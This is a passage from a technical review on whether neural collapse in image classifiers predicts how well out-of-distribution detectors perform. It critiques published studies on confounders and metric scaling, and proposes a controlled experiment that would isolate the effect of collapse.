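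The difference between the columns fits the geometry. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure self-duality (NC3) with a quantity equal to $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the matrix of weights and the matrix of class means. It was 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13s (cosines of 0.94 to 0.98) and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs (cosines of 0.37 to 0.57). A score like CTM, which treats the weight vectors as class prototypes, should work better for the VGG-13s. But the ViTs also differ from the VGG-13s in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison cannot show that weaker collapse changed which scores performed best.

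### From collapse metrics to a choice of detector

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed eight metrics of NC1, NC2 and NC3 from the training features and weights. For each pair of model configurations, they measured how much the collapse metrics differed and how much the rankings of the detectors differed, then correlated the two sets of differences with a Mantel test. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across four groups of models, the three VGG-13 training methods and the ViTs. It was 0.32 to 0.59 after they controlled for performance on familiar data, and it remained significant in three of the four groups after they also controlled for the training dataset.

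This test concerns how the detectors rank, not how well any of them works. If every detector's AUROC were ten points lower on one network than on another, the two rankings could still be identical. The correlation is therefore no evidence that more collapsed networks detect novel inputs better.

To use the correlation for choosing detectors, they trained a logistic regression for each detector on the VGG-13s to predict from the eight metrics whether that detector would be among the best. They then applied the regressions to the ResNet-18s and got a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 detectors. They scored the shortlist by its regret, the AUGRC of its best detector minus that of the best detector overall.

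| Novel inputs | Always CTM | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is that the predicted shortlist has 55–80% less regret than CTM, the best fixed detector. Much of that reduction comes from the shortlist having eight detectors instead of one, since even a random shortlist beats CTM. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted shortlist reduces regret by 36% for near and mid inputs and 65% for far ones. A user also cannot tell which of the eight detectors is best without novel inputs to test them on.

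The method did not carry over to less similar networks. On fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one. The method also standardises its metrics within each architecture, so someone with a single network of a new type has no others to standardise it against.

Two of the metrics may partly reflect the number of classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divide the usual NC1 by the number of classes a second time. On their scale, VGG-13s trained on Tiny ImageNet (0.0021) are more collapsed than those trained on CIFAR-10 (0.0081). Multiplying by the number of classes, 200 and 10, gives the usual values of 0.42 and 0.08 and reverses the order. They attribute CTM's success on Tiny ImageNet partly to strong variability collapse, but whether the collapse is strong depends on this choice of scale.

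The other metric is the average distance of the pairwise cosines from $-1/(C-1)$. For the CIFAR-10 class means, this distance is 0.245, but the cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.065. The two values cannot both be right for centred means of nearly equal length, because the cosines of such means must average about $-1/9$. The code may differ from the published formula. The same metric, computed on the classifier weights, had the strongest correlation with the rankings in three of the four groups.

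### Width and double descent

Ben Ammar and colleagues, several of whom also developed NECO, compared how well different networks detect novel inputs. They varied the width of four architectures from 1 to 128 channels and looked for double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can just fit its training set, and then falls again.

Their theory covers a least-squares classifier with two classes and Gaussian inputs, trained on $n$ examples with $p$ input features. They measure risk by how far the classifier's confidence is from ideal on familiar and novel inputs, and they derive it without using collapse. Up to constant factors, the part of the risk due to noise grows with $p/(n-p-1)$ when $p$ is below $n$. With 100 examples, this factor is about 1 at 50 features and 10 at 90, and the risk is infinite at 100. Beyond that point the factor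 becomes $n/(p-n-1)$, which falls to about 1 at 200 features.

They changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained the convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs, with five seeds per setting. AUROC showed a double descent for scores based on logits and for hybrids such as NECO, but not always for scores based on features alone. To explain why only some architectures gained from extra width, they divided the NC1 of the best narrow network by that of the widest one. A ratio above 1 means that the wide network is more collapsed. The table compares this ratio with the ratio of accuracies (wide to narrow) and gives the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, first for the narrow network and then for the wide one.

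| Network | NC1 ratio | Accuracy ratio | Maximum softmax | Energy | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block CNN | 0.88 | 0.99 | 74.3% → 72.7% | 70.8% → 70.2% | 72.4% → 70.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 71.2% → 75.4% | 67.6% → 73.6% | 69.9% → 75.3% |
| Swin | 1.70 | 1.07 | 61.9% → 65.4% | 55.5% → 66.9% | 62.6% → 68.1% |
| ViT | 2.32 | 0.89 | 65.2% → 63.0% | 63.1% → 66.8% | 66.3% → 67.4% |

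Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that NC1 tracks detection better than accuracy does. This conclusion depends on the ViT, the only one of the four architectures for which the NC1 and accuracy ratios predict opposite changes in detection. Even for the ViT, maximum softmax got worse with width, as accuracy would predict. The size of the NC1 ratio also does not predict the size of the gain. The ViT has the largest ratio, but its energy score gained 3.7 points, while Swin's gained 11.4. Ben Ammar and colleagues call for studies on broader datasets before anyone generalises the finding.

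The training set-up also limits what the study can show about ordinary networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. Because a fifth of the labels in the study are wrong, a network can collapse completely only by memorising those wrong labels. Most networks in use never have to memorise wrong labels to this extent.

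### What else changes with collapse

Collapse can correlate with detection without affecting it if something else, most obviously accuracy, influences both. Suppose that a detector has an AUROC of 95% for familiar images that the network classifies correctly and 60% for those it misclassifies. At 90% accuracy, the overall AUROC is 91.5%, and at 95% accuracy it is 93.25%. Longer training that raises accuracy and tightens the classes would then make collapse look helpful, even if the features of novel inputs did not change.

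Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier remove this effect by leaving out misclassified familiar images, but accuracy may also reflect better features in general. Its relation to detection is also nonlinear. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation. A linear control for accuracy would therefore leave some of its influence in the estimate for collapse.

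Training length has a similar effect. A network at epoch 350 is more collapsed than one at epoch 60, but it has also had more weight updates and usually a lower learning rate. The correlation that Haas and colleagues found over whole training runs could therefore be due to these other differences rather than to collapse.

Varying a network's width also changes its number of feature dimensions. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its first stage and 512 features, so a version with one channel has 8 features, too few for the nine-dimensional simplex of ten classes. A version with eight channels has 64 features, and a random direction has on average 14% of its squared length in the class subspace, compared with 1.8% at 512 features. Wide networks can therefore collapse more fully and also have more dimensions outside the class subspace for novel inputs, a difference that NC1 does not measure.

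The training data can also bias the correlation in the opposite direction. Classifiers trained on a single domain, like those of Yang, Kar and colleagues, can collapse strongly and also do badly on images from other domains. Pooling them with classifiers trained on more varied images would make collapse look harmful, even if the narrow training data caused both.

Pretraining could also make collapse look harmful. Fine-tuned ViTs are less collapsed than networks trained from scratch, and they have already learned features for many classes outside the new training set. Those features may help to separate novel inputs whether or not the training classes are tight. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that they may also hurt detection. For example, if a network pretrained on dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes is fine-tuned only on dogs, the dog region may stretch to cover all four.

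The correlation between collapse and detection can be positive or negative depending on the detection score, as with the ViT in the width study. Some scores also depend on quantities that change alongside collapse. For example, weight decay strengthens collapse, but it also changes the size of the weights and therefore the scale of the logits, which directly affects the energy score. If detection with the energy score improves as weight decay increases, the change in logit scale alone could be the cause.

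A similar problem arises when a study averages over near and far inputs. If stronger collapse added 4 points of AUROC on each far dataset and removed 2 points on each near one, a benchmark with four far and two near datasets would show an average gain of 2 points, while one with two far and four near datasets would show no change. Comparisons across training sets have another problem. Networks collapse most on datasets such as CIFAR-10, and networks trained on these datasets are often tested with house numbers and textures, which are easy to detect, so collapse correlates with the ease of the test.

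NC1 measures different things on training and test images. Suppose the training features of two classes sit exactly at +1 and −1, so that training NC1 is 0. If 5% of test images land on the wrong point, the test class means are at +0.9 and −0.9, the variance within each class is 0.19, and test NC1 is $0.19/0.81/2 \approx 0.12$. If 1% land on the wrong point, test NC1 is about 0.02. Test NC1 is therefore partly a measure of accuracy, and it will correlate with detection for the same reasons accuracy does. Training NC1 avoids this problem, but it cannot distinguish the two networks because it is 0 for both. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use training data for all their metrics.

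### An experiment that would isolate collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say the missing test is to train networks with controlled degrees of collapse. The collapse loss of Haas and colleagues came close to this, but it acted on several metrics at once.

1. Train a set of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with one recipe, each from a different random start, until training accuracy levels off.
2. Make five copies of each network and continue training all of them with the same batches, learning rate and number of epochs. The only difference is a penalty $(\log \text{NC1} - \log t)^2$ on the training features, where the target $t$ takes five values. The middle value is the NC1 that networks reach without the penalty, so that copy shows whether adding a penalty has an effect of its own.
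3. Choose the range of targets in a pilot run with separate seeds, so that average test accuracy stays within about 0.2 points across the five. In the main run, compare novel inputs only with familiar test images that all five copies classify correctly.
4. Evaluate every copy with several scores that use different information, such as maximum softmax, energy, nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, and ViM. Fix their settings on familiar data, and report near and far novel datasets separately.
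5. Compare the copies by their assigned target rather than by the NC1 they reach, because the NC1 a copy reaches may also depend on how well its training went.

Equalising accuracy afterwards by discarding networks that miss the range would be a mistake. Accuracy is partly a result of the intervention, so this could create a difference between the groups that collapse did not cause. Even the pilot has a drawback, because it would hide any benefit that collapse brings by raising accuracy.

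The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest difference in AUROC that matters. Ray's five runs with centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points in average AUROC. At that spread, a comparison of two independent groups needs about 12 networks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the 5% significance level, and about 46 for a half-point difference. Comparing copies that share a starting network should take fewer, as long as the differences between copies vary less than the networks do.

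The experimenters would also have to measure the class angles, the alignment of the weights and the spread in the residual subspace, because the penalty acts only on NC1 and a network could meet its target by moving the class means apart instead of tightening the classes. If these quantities stay similar and AUROC changes steadily with the target, NC1 is causing the change. If AUROC doesn't change with the target but still correlates with NC1 across ordinary training runs, collapse is only a marker of something else, such as how far training has progressed.
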